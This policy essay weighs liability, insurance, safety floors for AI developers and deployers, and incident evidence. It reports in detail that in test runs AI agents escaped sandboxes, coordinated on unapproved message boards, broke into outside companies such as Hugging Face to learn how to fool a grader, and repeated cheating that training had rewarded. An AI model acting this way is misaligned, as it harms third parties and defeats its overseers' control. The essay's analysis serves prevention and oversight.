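Compulsory insurance could help by making developers pay before anything goes wrong. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer or the developer's investors agreed to take on its financial risk. Insurers would have their own money at stake, so they could demand tests, charge more for weak safeguards and refuse the worst risks. *Insuring emerging risks (2024)* also proposes compulsory cover for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some harms and larger punitive damages for risks that insurers cannot cover. It would ease the rules for technologies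 that prove safer than what they replace, perhaps including self-driving cars.

Insurers often cover AI risks without pricing them. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* describes "silent AI", meaning liabilities that a policy neither includes nor excludes. For example, a doctor's malpractice policy may have to pay for a mistake that began in an AI notes tool. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent, according to a report cited in the article. Premiums that don't reflect AI risk give the doctor no reason to choose a safer tool.

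Some insurers are starting to exclude these risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. This caution is understandable because insurers depend on most customers having no claim in a given year, and a defect in one widely used model could produce claims from 1,000 hospitals in the same week. But a hospital without cover must pay claims from its own budget, and a patient injured by a small clinic's tool may receive very little compensation.

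Insurers might refuse to sell the cover that a law required. The requirement would then in effect ban new models from any developer that could not set aside billions of dollars of its own. If insurers did sell, the legislature would still have to set the minimum cover, and no private insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed this problem for nuclear power by requiring reactor owners to insure up to a limit and capping their liability above it. Weil rejects this approach for AI because it removes the developer's incentive to prevent the largest disasters. He thinks the cap was more defensible for reactors because regulators know how to make them safe.

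Insurance is a promising way to deal with moderate harms, such as a week of wrong payments or a stolen database, once insurers have enough claims to estimate the risk. Weil himself describes compulsory insurance as partly regulation that applies before any harm occurs.

### Harms outside the reach of a court

Some harms leave nobody to compensate, and human extinction is the extreme case. Others have no identifiable victim or no legally recognised cause. Weil's examples are political disinformation and the pressure that one company's progress puts on its rivals. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI then took less care because it felt rushed, no court would make Meta pay for harm caused by OpenAI's model. Weil would address such problems with subsidies for safety research, international agreements and perhaps direct rules on open-weight models.

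Small harms also escape liability, because suing would cost each victim more than they lost. If a faulty agent costs 100,000 people £5 each, the total is £500,000, but none of them will hire a lawyer. The Melbourne gym customer lost only a place on a waitlist. Class actions and claims by public authorities can combine small losses, and the AI LEAD Act would allow both. Where neither is available, liability gives a developer little reason to prevent frequent minor misbehaviour, even though it may be an early sign of more serious problems.

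Open-weight models make it harder to find someone who can pay for harm. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever runs a model should be liable for its actions, whether Google or an individual using DeepSeek at home. This would work for Google, which can pay damages and has a reputation to protect. But a fraudster running a model at home is already breaking the law and probably could not pay a large judgment.

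Making the original developer pay is more promising in principle, because the developer can test the model or withhold the weights before publication. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its model to build a weapon. But the EU's product rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and an American court could not easily collect damages from Moonshot in Beijing. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce one another's judgments, but doubts it is feasible.

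Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers are easier to hold liable. They have assets and can see which accounts are behaving suspiciously. Lior thinks they may deserve a share of the liability when their choices contribute to harm. Liability would give them a reason to vet customers and close abusive accounts, though it would not affect copies that people run on their own machines.

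## How rules on deployers change developers' spending on safety

A legal duty on one company in the supply chain also changes how much the others find it worthwhile to spend on safety. If the law requires a clinic to catch errors made by its AI notes tool, the developer of the underlying model may leave more of them for the clinic to catch, which economists call free-riding. If the developer cut its safety work by more than the clinic added, patients would be worse off than with no rule.

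*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) proves that weak safety rules can backfire in a game, a mathematical model in which each firm's best choice depends on the other's. Only some weak rules backfire, and only under certain assumptions about how the firms share revenue and how their safety work adds up. The headline of Gizmodo's report on the paper, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026), greatly overstates this result.

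### Two firms and a safety floor

The first firm in the game is a developer with a general-purpose model. The second, the deployer, adapts the model for one field and brings the product to market. In the notes example, "deployer" would cover both the medical software company and the hospital.

The government moves first and can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the finished product, or both. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety and in performance. The deployer builds on the model and can increase its safety and performance but not reduce them. Customers pay more for a product that is safer or works better, and the two firms split the revenue in a fixed proportion. Either firm can pull out, but then neither earns anything.

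Laufer and colleagues compare the developer's work to a base camp from which the deployer climbs. If the law requires the deployer to reach a certain level of safety, the developer can save money by doing less safety work and leaving the rest to the deployer.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), includes a simpler game that models only safety. The developer adds safety *a* and the deployer adds safety *b*. Revenue equals total safety, *a* + *b*, and the firms split it equally. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit costs more than the last. The developer's payoff is (*a* + *b*)/2 − *a*², and the deployer's is (*a* + *b*)/2 − *b*².

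With no rule, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Both firms stop at 0.25, so total safety is 0.5, and each firm's payoff is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Both firms would do better if each added 0.5, since each would then earn 0.25. They don't, because each pays the full cost of its own improvements and gets half the benefit. A promise to do more would not help, because the developer knows that the deployer moves last and would gain by going back to 0.25. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that this problem is a general one. As *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises his result, when people share a joint output and cannot see one another's effort, no way of dividing that output generally produces the best level of effort.

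Suppose the law requires a total of 0.45 and places the duty on the deployer alone. The firms already reach 0.5, but the developer now knows that the deployer must cover any shortfall below 0.45. If the developer adds nothing, it earns half of 0.45, or 0.225, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. The deployer then has to supply all 0.45 itself, and its payoff falls to 0.0225. It still complies, because that is better than leaving the market, and the product is less safe than it was before the law.

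The same thing happens for any deployer floor between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, half the revenue from a barely compliant product is less than the 0.1875 the developer already earns, so the developer doesn't change its behavior. Above 0.5, the deployer would lose money if it did all the safety work, so the developer has to contribute, and the finished product is safer than it would have been without the floor.

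Setting minimum safety levels for both firms can work much better. If the law requires 0.3 from the developer and 0.6 from the finished product, each firm adds 0.3 and earns 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21. Both gain because the law enforces a bargain that neither could trust the other to keep.

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Total safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
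| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer floor of 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| Deployer floor of 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer floor of 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.2625 |
| Floors of 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Floors of 0.5 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues proved that a deployer floor can backfire or benefit both firms in the fuller game, where firms also invest in performance and costs rise with the square of investment. Some deployer floor will backfire whenever both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule. That condition fails if safety work makes performance work much more expensive. A floor can benefit both firms only if, in addition, the two kinds of work don't lower each other's costs too much. If they do, the market already gives firms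 enough reason to invest in both.

### Which rules backfire

A strict rule on deployers does not backfire in this game, nor does any rule on the developer alone. The two differ in which firm bears the cost. Under a deployer floor of 0.6, the developer adds just enough safety to keep the deployer in business and takes nearly all the profit. Under a developer floor of 0.4, the deployer gains and the developer loses. A developer floor above about 0.68 would make the developer quit, and a deployer floor above 2 would make both firms quit.

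A government that prefers to regulate deployers can prevent backfiring at every deployer floor by adding a developer floor of 0.25, which demands no more than the developer already does. A much lower developer floor isn't enough. With a developer floor of 0.1 and a deployer floor of 0.45, the developer drops to 0.1 and the total still falls to 0.45. California's SB 53 works a little like the higher floor, since it holds large developers to the safety frameworks they have published, although a developer can revise its framework.

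The revenue split partly determines how likely a legislature is to set a floor in the harmful range. If the developer received a fifth of the revenue instead of half, only deployer floors between 0.45 and 0.5 would backfire. In the fuller game, Laufer and colleagues found that rules backfired in a narrow set of cases, with modest effects on safety, while a wider set of rules benefited both firms. So even under the game's assumptions, the results support regulating both firms more than leaving deployers alone.

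A legislature might require less safety than the market already supplies, partly because a single minimum standard has to fit many kinds of business. A standard that would improve the worst notes tools could be slightly lower than what the better ones already achieve, and lead the developers of the better ones to spend less on safety.

### Contracts and competition

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled different commercial arrangements and found that minimum safety rules did not backfire. They raised safety investment whether they applied to the developer or to deployers. In the model, one developer sells access to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Only the deployers bear the losses from accidents, through damaged reputations or penalties. The developer first chooses its safety spending, then each deployer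 negotiates a fee, and finally the deployers choose their own safety spending and compete for customers.

The timing of the fee helps explain the difference, because a developer that has skimped on safety has a worse product to offer when it negotiates. A similar change to the worked case has the same effect. In this version, the deployer keeps all the revenue and pays the developer a fixed fee, agreed after the developer has finished, equal to half of what the deployer stands to gain. With no rule, the developer still adds 0.25, but the deployer adds 0.5 because it now keeps the full benefit of its own improvements.

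A rule could require the deployer to meet a safety floor of 0.7, just below the 0.75 that it and the developer reach together without the rule. If the developer then contributed nothing, its payoff would fall from 0.1875 to 0.105, because the deployer would spend so much on safety that little would be left to share. A floor of 0.9 would raise the developer's contribution from 0.25 to 0.3.

Developers commonly charge by the amount of text processed, at prices they set after training a model. That is closer to Tsoy's arrangement than to a fixed share of revenue, so rules on deployers are less likely to backfire when deployers make ordinary purchases of access. But Tsoy finds that the developer may still spend too little on safety, because part of the benefit goes to others, and that strict rules may slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The analysis covers only lower-impact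 errors, such as offensive language or unqualified advice, not catastrophic risks.

Competition between developers could also help, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge. In the original case with a floor of 0.45, a deployer earns 0.0225 with a developer that adds nothing and 0.1875 with one that adds 0.25. It would switch to the second developer if it could tell them apart, but often it can't. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that no actor in the supply chain fully understands how the whole system works, and that users may not know about failures identified upstream.

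A deployer could also write safety requirements into its contract, which the original game doesn't allow, so the two firms would in effect set their own safety floor. A large bank might negotiate access to test results, to check the developer's work, and a right to a refund. A family doctor who clicks to accept standard terms cannot, so the game describes the doctor's position better than the bank's. Rules that make developers disclose test results would reduce free-riding by helping buyers compare models and enforce safety requirements in their contracts.

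### When safety does not add up

Both games assume that a deployer can add to the safety a developer provides. That is reasonable for offensive language, which a deployer can filter, but much less so for a hidden tendency to get around restrictions, which the deployer may never notice. If a product is only as safe as its weakest part, the deployer's work can't make up for a developer that does nothing. In that case, an enforced minimum safety level for the finished product forces the developer to do its share or lose the sale, and the rule no longer backfires.

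A single total also doesn't show when the protection applies. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during research and testing, before any customer had access to the models. A filter that a clinic adds later protects nobody during such tests. If a deployer rule led a developer to spend less on making the model itself safe, the product could still meet the legal standard while the developer's experiments became more dangerous. This is a stronger reason to regulate developers directly than the fall from 0.5 to 0.45.

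Laufer and colleagues note in a footnote to the June 2025 version that later training to improve performance can also degrade a model's safety, although the game assumes that the deployer never reduces it. If such training wiped out half of the safety the developer had added in the worked case, the developer would get half as much for its effort and would add only 0.125, of which 0.0625 would survive. Total safety would fall from 0.5 to about 0.31, even without any regulation. Requiring deployers to retest a model after changing it would address this problem directly, while a rule on the developer alone would not.

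The game assumes that deployers always obey. Poor enforcement could make backfiring worse or prevent it, depending on what the developer expects. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that the deployer will ignore a floor of 0.45, its best choice is to cut its contribution by half, to 0.125. Safety is then 0.45 if the deployer complies and 0.375 if it doesn't. But if the developer thinks compliance is less than 40% likely, its best choice is to act as if there were no rule. A software vendor would have had little reason to rely on its customers' diligence under New York City's weakly enforced hiring law.

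Without regulation, the market provides almost no protection against many of the harms that lead governments to act. Customers pay for an agent that doesn't lose their money, but they may pay nothing extra for one that treats a stranger on a waitlist fairly, or for a screening tool that is fair to the applicants it rejects. Laufer and colleagues point out that regulation can't backfire where firms would have spent nothing on safety anyway, because there is no spending to cut. A modest duty to protect strangers is therefore unlikely to make them worse off. The backfiring result applies best to faults that buyers notice and care about, where the case for regulation is weakest.

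Actual deployer duties also look different from a floor. Article 26 of the EU AI Act mostly requires procedures, such as training overseers and keeping logs. A developer never did this work for the hospital, so it cannot save money by leaving the hospital to do it. The developer could still test less, expecting overseers to catch more mistakes, but this would put patients at risk because people often miss them.

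### Evidence from other industries

Laufer and colleagues call their findings theoretical and warn against reading them as observations about current policy. They found few observable cases in AI, which is unsurprising because the main deployer duties in Europe and Colorado do not yet apply. They instead use older disputes, each of which supports part of their argument.

CompuServe, an early internet company, did not moderate what its users posted, and in 1991 a court held that it was not liable for a defamatory post. Prodigy, another early internet company, employed moderators, and in 1995 a court found it liable because it had moderated. Congress passed Section 230, which protects online services from liability for users' posts, partly out of concern that companies would otherwise stop moderating. This is good evidence that legislators took perverse incentives seriously, but the incentive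 was different from the one in the game. Companies had a reason to stop moderating because it exposed them to liability, whereas the developer in the game spends less on safety because the deployer has to do more.

California's Proposition 22, passed in 2020, gave app-based drivers modest guarantees on pay and health costs while classifying them as contractors instead of employees. Ride and delivery platforms spent record sums campaigning for it. Their support fits the prediction that the upstream company can profit from a weak rule, but it does not establish that the measure backfired by leaving drivers with less protection than they would have had without it.

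Amazon's delivery arrangements resemble the game more closely. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving delivery firms that worked under Amazon's strict financial and managerial policies, and Amazon argued that the contractors were responsible. As a remedy, labour regulators have promoted "joint employment", under which both companies owe duties to the workers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states a general principle from the economics of accident law that if several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them without liability encourages that party to invest too little in preventing it. Still, crash investigations cannot show how much Amazon would have spent on safety if its contractors had owed no duties.

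In the British food trade, by contrast, a duty on retailers led to more checks on their suppliers. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a shop accused of selling unsafe food could defend itself by proving that it had taken all reasonable precautions. Supermarkets began inspecting their suppliers, and in 1998 their trade association published a common standard for food manufacturers. Supermarkets could do this because they were large, could inspect factories, and could switch suppliers. A clinic that buys access to one of a handful of leading models has none of these advantages, though a national health service buying for thousands of clinics has some of them.

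### Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones

A deployer floor of 0.45 does harm only while it stays at that level. If the legislature later raised it to 0.6, or added a duty on developers, the product would be safer than with no rule. The case for accepting a weak rule now therefore depends partly on how it affects the chances of getting a better one.

Brennan, Kak and Myers West wrote in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (2025) that weak regulation is as bad as none. They wrote this during a fight over a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, when defeating the ban could easily have looked like enough. Michael Dickens is more favourable to weak rules in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026), even though he wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe. He thinks weak rules can reveal dangerous incidents, create institutions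 that a stricter law would need, and make politicians more comfortable with regulation.

They could also lead to what Dickens calls regulation fatigue, in which politicians ask why they need more rules when they already have some. He looked for evidence on which effect is stronger and found it inconclusive. The most rigorous work he found was a 1983 meta-analysis of the foot-in-the-door effect, the idea that someone who agrees to a small request will more readily agree to a larger one. Its results were mixed and sometimes showed the opposite effect. Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about legislatures, where the members who pass the first law may have lost their seats before the second is considered.

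Recent AI laws don't settle whether weak rules lead to stronger ones either. The retreats in Colorado, the EU and New York suggest that ambitious rules are hard to keep, but they don't show that weak rules fail to grow stronger. The White House accord did later gain deadlines, and Amodei, who had signed it, later proposed a binding law. But the break-ins of summer 2026 could explain both the accord and the pressure for stronger rules. Dickens raises the same difficulty about older examples, where a change in public attitudes may have produced both the weak law and the strong one that followed.

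Advocates also have limited time. Dickens would generally rather they spend it on strong rules, but he notes that campaigners gave up little by supporting SB 53 or the RAISE Act because neither bill was competing with a stronger one. A deployer law that took up a legislature's whole session would be a worse use of their time, especially if legislators could then claim that they had dealt with AI.

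The payoffs in the worked case suggest that the developer would resist a stronger law. It earns 0.225 under the deployer floor of 0.45 but would earn only 0.21 with floors on both firms, so it has a reason to defend the weak rule once it exists. The deployer would benefit from the change, since its payoff would rise from 0.0225 to 0.21. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds a similar divergence in a study of competition policy, where measures that make deployers compete harder on quality tend to lower deployers' profits and raise the developer's. Deployers such as hospitals and banks that now lobby to soften their own duties might do better to campaign for duties on the developers who supply them.

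## Where failures start: the evidence from incidents

A rule that leads a developer to spend less on safety does harm only if the lost spending would have prevented harm. Past incidents are the best available evidence of who could have prevented which harms. One test is to ask which single improvement would have prevented each incident, with everything else unchanged: a better-behaved model, a more careful deployer, a blocked wrongdoer or a better-informed user.

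An incident counts as preventable by a better model or a more careful deployer only if someone could realistically have made that improvement at the time. Otherwise every incident would count as preventable by the deployer, who could always have chosen not to deploy the system. Either improvement would have prevented some incidents. If a better model would have prevented six incidents out of ten and a more careful deployer seven, at least three are counted twice, so a funder can't turn those figures into shares of a budget.

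### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. AI agents escaped from a test environment designed to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Most of the agents were running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

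OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names several causes, starting with training that had rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of cheating had become more common as training went on. OpenAI adds that developers sometimes want an agent to find shortcuts, so it is hard to draw the line between acceptable shortcuts and cheating.

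The agents also rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The longer OpenAI let agents reason, the more likely they were to join these discussions.

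OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards it gives customers to measure the models' full abilities. In later experiments, restoring the standard instructions and software around the model made it less likely to attack outside systems, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI says that the monitors it now runs on models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

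Staff had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board and found agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents using such a board during the same hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another way out.

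Stopping the June run would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible came from runs launched on 7 July or later. OpenAI halted its tests in July, but the problem returned as soon as they resumed. A rule against restarting a test until somebody could explain the agents' behaviour might have worked. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, although colleagues had seen it weeks earlier.

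### Why both sides can claim the case

For supporters of alignment research, this is the best example so far. No outsider misused the model and no customer was involved, so neither checks on customers nor duties on hospitals or banks would have helped. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking a real company was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes the reasoning of one of them: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board alerted OpenAI.

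Some agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and withdrew, so the training had not made every agent behave badly. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and at that scale even rare misbehaviour is likely to occur somewhere. If only one agent in 10,000 would set up an unapproved message board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would do so is about 86%, and others could then join it. A better-behaved model would have prevented the break-in only if it had been extremely reliable or if agents had also been much less willing to follow one another.

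Supporters of deployer accountability can point out that OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer. It chose the tasks, removed the safeguards and carried on after three warnings, and Treasury Secretary Bessent blamed its management. A bank that ignored three warnings about its software would get little sympathy for blaming the software. However, a typical deployer law would not have helped, because such laws seldom cover laboratory testing before release.

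Security fixes may also become less dependable. OpenAI had tested its isolation measures, but the agents got past them through previously unknown flaws. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The case for user education is weakest, since the users were OpenAI's own researchers, who know these models as well as anyone. Clearer instructions might still have helped. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders could not judge how clearly it told them what was off limits.

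### What METR and Redwood Research concluded

OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents. They concluded that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

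Wijk and colleagues explain the motive differently from OpenAI, which describes the search for answers online as a primary driver. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours. But the agents believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

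On either explanation, removing the tasks that no model had ever solved would probably have prevented this incident, with little lost. But a model that attacks another company to hide its cheating from a grader has a serious fault, and removing those tasks would not fix it. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for stopping or asking for help when a task appears broken, which addresses the behaviour more directly.

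OpenAI set the dates that the researchers could investigate, and OpenAI's safeguards and handling of the incident were out of scope. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and describe those agents as often unreliable. Their report therefore independently supports the claim that the models misbehaved, but the account of missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI has little reason to invent warnings it failed to act on, though it could have left some out.

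### Anthropic's reversal and Meta's disclosure

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first three Claude break-ins. It described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because of the faulty network setting.

Anthropic withdrew that judgement after a fuller analysis and the discovery of a fourth case, concluding that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points in its attack, changing the model's input to make it clearer that it was on the real internet. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely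 to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

In a simulated test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. A network setting cannot explain that difference, but a correct one would have prevented all four break-ins, so these cases also have two explanations, the model's behavior and the network setting.

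Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems during a test. A Meta spokesperson blamed a configuration error by Irregular, an outside testing firm (quoted in Willison, 2026). Irregular was also Anthropic's partner in the tests that went wrong, so five incidents at two developers involved the same supplier. Better checks on its test environments could have prevented all five. Meta promised a full retrospective (Fortune, 2026). Meta's first explanation closely resembles the one Anthropic gave and then withdrew, so it is weak evidence that the model was not at fault.

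### Robodebt

The Australian government caused far more harm with simple arithmetic when it used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019. The system took the income a person's employer had reported to the tax office, divided it evenly across the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had declared. But benefits depended on the person's actual earnings in each fortnight.

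Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income for the next 13 fortnights on benefits. If the employer had given the whole year as the period of work, the system would spread the income evenly at A$1,000 a fortnight and calculate that the person had failed to declare A$13,000.

Officials had compared these records before, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Robodebt was planned to cover about 867,000 possible overpayments from three financial years, roughly 14 times as many per year. People now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were five years old. In pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times'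 *Report* (2023). Officials still left the compliance team's phone number off the letters, to push people towards the website.

Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, recorded that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts. In June 2026 he approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million. AAP put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1.7 billion that ministers had expected to save over five years from the package that included Robodebt.

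*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", in a passage quoted by Prime Minister Albanese. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. The commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the legal problem from coming to light, and found that the ombudsman and the appeals tribunal had done nothing effective to stop the scheme.

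Alignment research could not have prevented this, because the system did what officials wanted. A modern AI model asked to write the program might have objected that averaging was unlawful, but officials had already heard much the same from lawyers. Keeping the old manual checks would have prevented most of the harm, so the right remedy is a more careful deployer.

Robodebt is weaker evidence that new duties will make deployers careful. The law already required officials to use actual fortnightly income, and they ignored it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people a clear way to challenge automated decisions, publishing the rules behind those decisions, and considering a body with the power to audit them. These measures are more promising than another duty because they help outsiders catch a deployer that knows it is breaking the law.

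Robodebt was "not technically an AI system", as the lawyer Raymond Sun told IDM in *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. It is still relevant because an agency could just as easily use AI to make unlawful demands. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission warned that future programmes using more advanced AI could be even more disastrous, because they would work faster and on a larger scale, and their failures would be harder to understand.

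### What incident counts can show about causes

A few well-documented cases cannot show how common each kind of failure is. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports, is the best-known attempt to track AI incidents. Stanford University's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, up from 149 in 2023. More failures, wider use of AI or greater interest from journalists could each explain the increase.

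The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies risks by cause, but it collects them from published papers and frameworks, so its percentages are not accident rates. More papers about rogue AI would raise the share of risks attributed to AI systems even if no such accident had happened. Of the 777 risks in the first version, published in 2024, the researchers attributed 51% to AI systems and 34% to people, with the rest unclear or due to something else. They placed 65% after deployment and 10% before it. The repository has since grown to more than 1,700 entries.

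METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count is strong evidence that the Hugging Face break-in was not an isolated case. But METR was looking specifically for misbehaving agents, so the count can't be used to judge whether they cause more or less harm than careless deployers.

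Even counting a single event can be difficult. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, has two entries that appear to describe the same Meta break-in. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error by the testing partner, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) refers to a "misconfigured AI model". Somebody sorting the entries by cause could blame the tester for one and the model for the other. The second entry also states that no damage occurred, yet a simple count would give the two entries more weight than Robodebt.

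Databases that depend on press coverage also miss failures that nobody notices. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, the two it reached had not detected the activity. Newspapers could report those cases only because Anthropic searched its records and published the results. Many wrongful rejections of job applicants also go unnoticed, so databases probably undercount failures from careless deployment too.

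Past incidents are an even poorer guide to more capable models. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an unauthorised attack, so a count of such attacks made in June 2026 would have been zero. Five years without one would not have proved that the risk was small, because even if attacks happened at an average rate of 0.6 a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. That calculation assumes a constant rate, which is unrealistic when models are improving quickly.

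One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, warned that the Hugging Face attack might be the last major warning shot. Sceptics can fairly reply that people can always claim the worst failures are still to come, and that no past record could disprove this. The absence of those failures from the record doesn't automatically favour alignment research either, since more capable AI would also let a careless government make a mistake like Robodebt faster.

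Thorough investigations of a few serious cases are likely to reveal more about causes than larger databases. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Anthropic's reversal is a good argument for this. A database editor who relied on its July statement would have recorded an operational failure, then had to add misalignment after the fuller analysis.

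### Applying the test

The table applies the single-improvement test to the main incidents and some smaller ones. The cases are not a representative sample, so counting the answers in each column would be misleading. Where a user intends harm, training a model to refuse counts as blocking the wrongdoer.

| Case | Better-behaved model | More careful deployer | Blocked wrongdoer | Better-informed user |
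|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Yes, if extremely reliable | Yes, by explaining the earlier escapes before restarting tests | No | Unlikely |
| Claude models break into real systems in four test incidents | Yes | Yes, by isolating the tests from the internet | No | No |
| Meta's model breaks into another company during a test | Probably | Yes, by isolating the test from the internet | No | No |
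| Robodebt | No | Yes, by keeping manual checks | No | Only for people who could then contest a debt |
| Air Canada's chatbot misstates the refund policy | Possibly | Yes, by checking answers against its own website | No | Only if the customer had checked the linked page |
| Fraudsters clone a voice to deceive a Swiss businessman | No | No, as no deployer was involved | Yes, through checks by the voice-cloning company or the bank | No |
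| An agent removes a stranger from a gym waitlist in Melbourne | Yes | No, as no deployer was involved | No | Possibly |
| An agent sends an engineer and his wife more than 500 messages | Yes | No, as no deployer was involved | No | Yes, by withholding access to his messages |

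## How to divide a limited budget among the four

Either a better-behaved model or a more careful deployer could have prevented most of the 2026 break-ins, so a government can't tell from those cases which of the two to fund. A sensible rule is to put each additional unit of money or member of staff wherever it will prevent the most harm, which economists call reasoning at the margin. This often leads to a different division of the budget from the popular argument that the biggest risk should get the biggest share.

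### The next million pounds

Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs a country £900 million a year and overreliance on chatbots costs £100 million. Banks already spend heavily on preventing fraud, so another £1 million would reduce it by only 0.1%, or £0.9 million. Hardly anyone has worked on overreliance, so another £1 million would reduce it by 2%, or £2 million. The money should therefore go to overreliance, even though it is the smaller problem. By the same reasoning, an enormous risk that nobody knows how to reduce should get little funding beyond what is needed to look for a way to reduce it.

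Returns usually fall as spending grows, because a sensible funder pays for the best projects first. The invented figures below show how much harm, in millions of pounds, each additional £1 million would prevent.

| Measure | First £1 million | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors for deployers | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Misuse prevention | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Alignment research | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| User education | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

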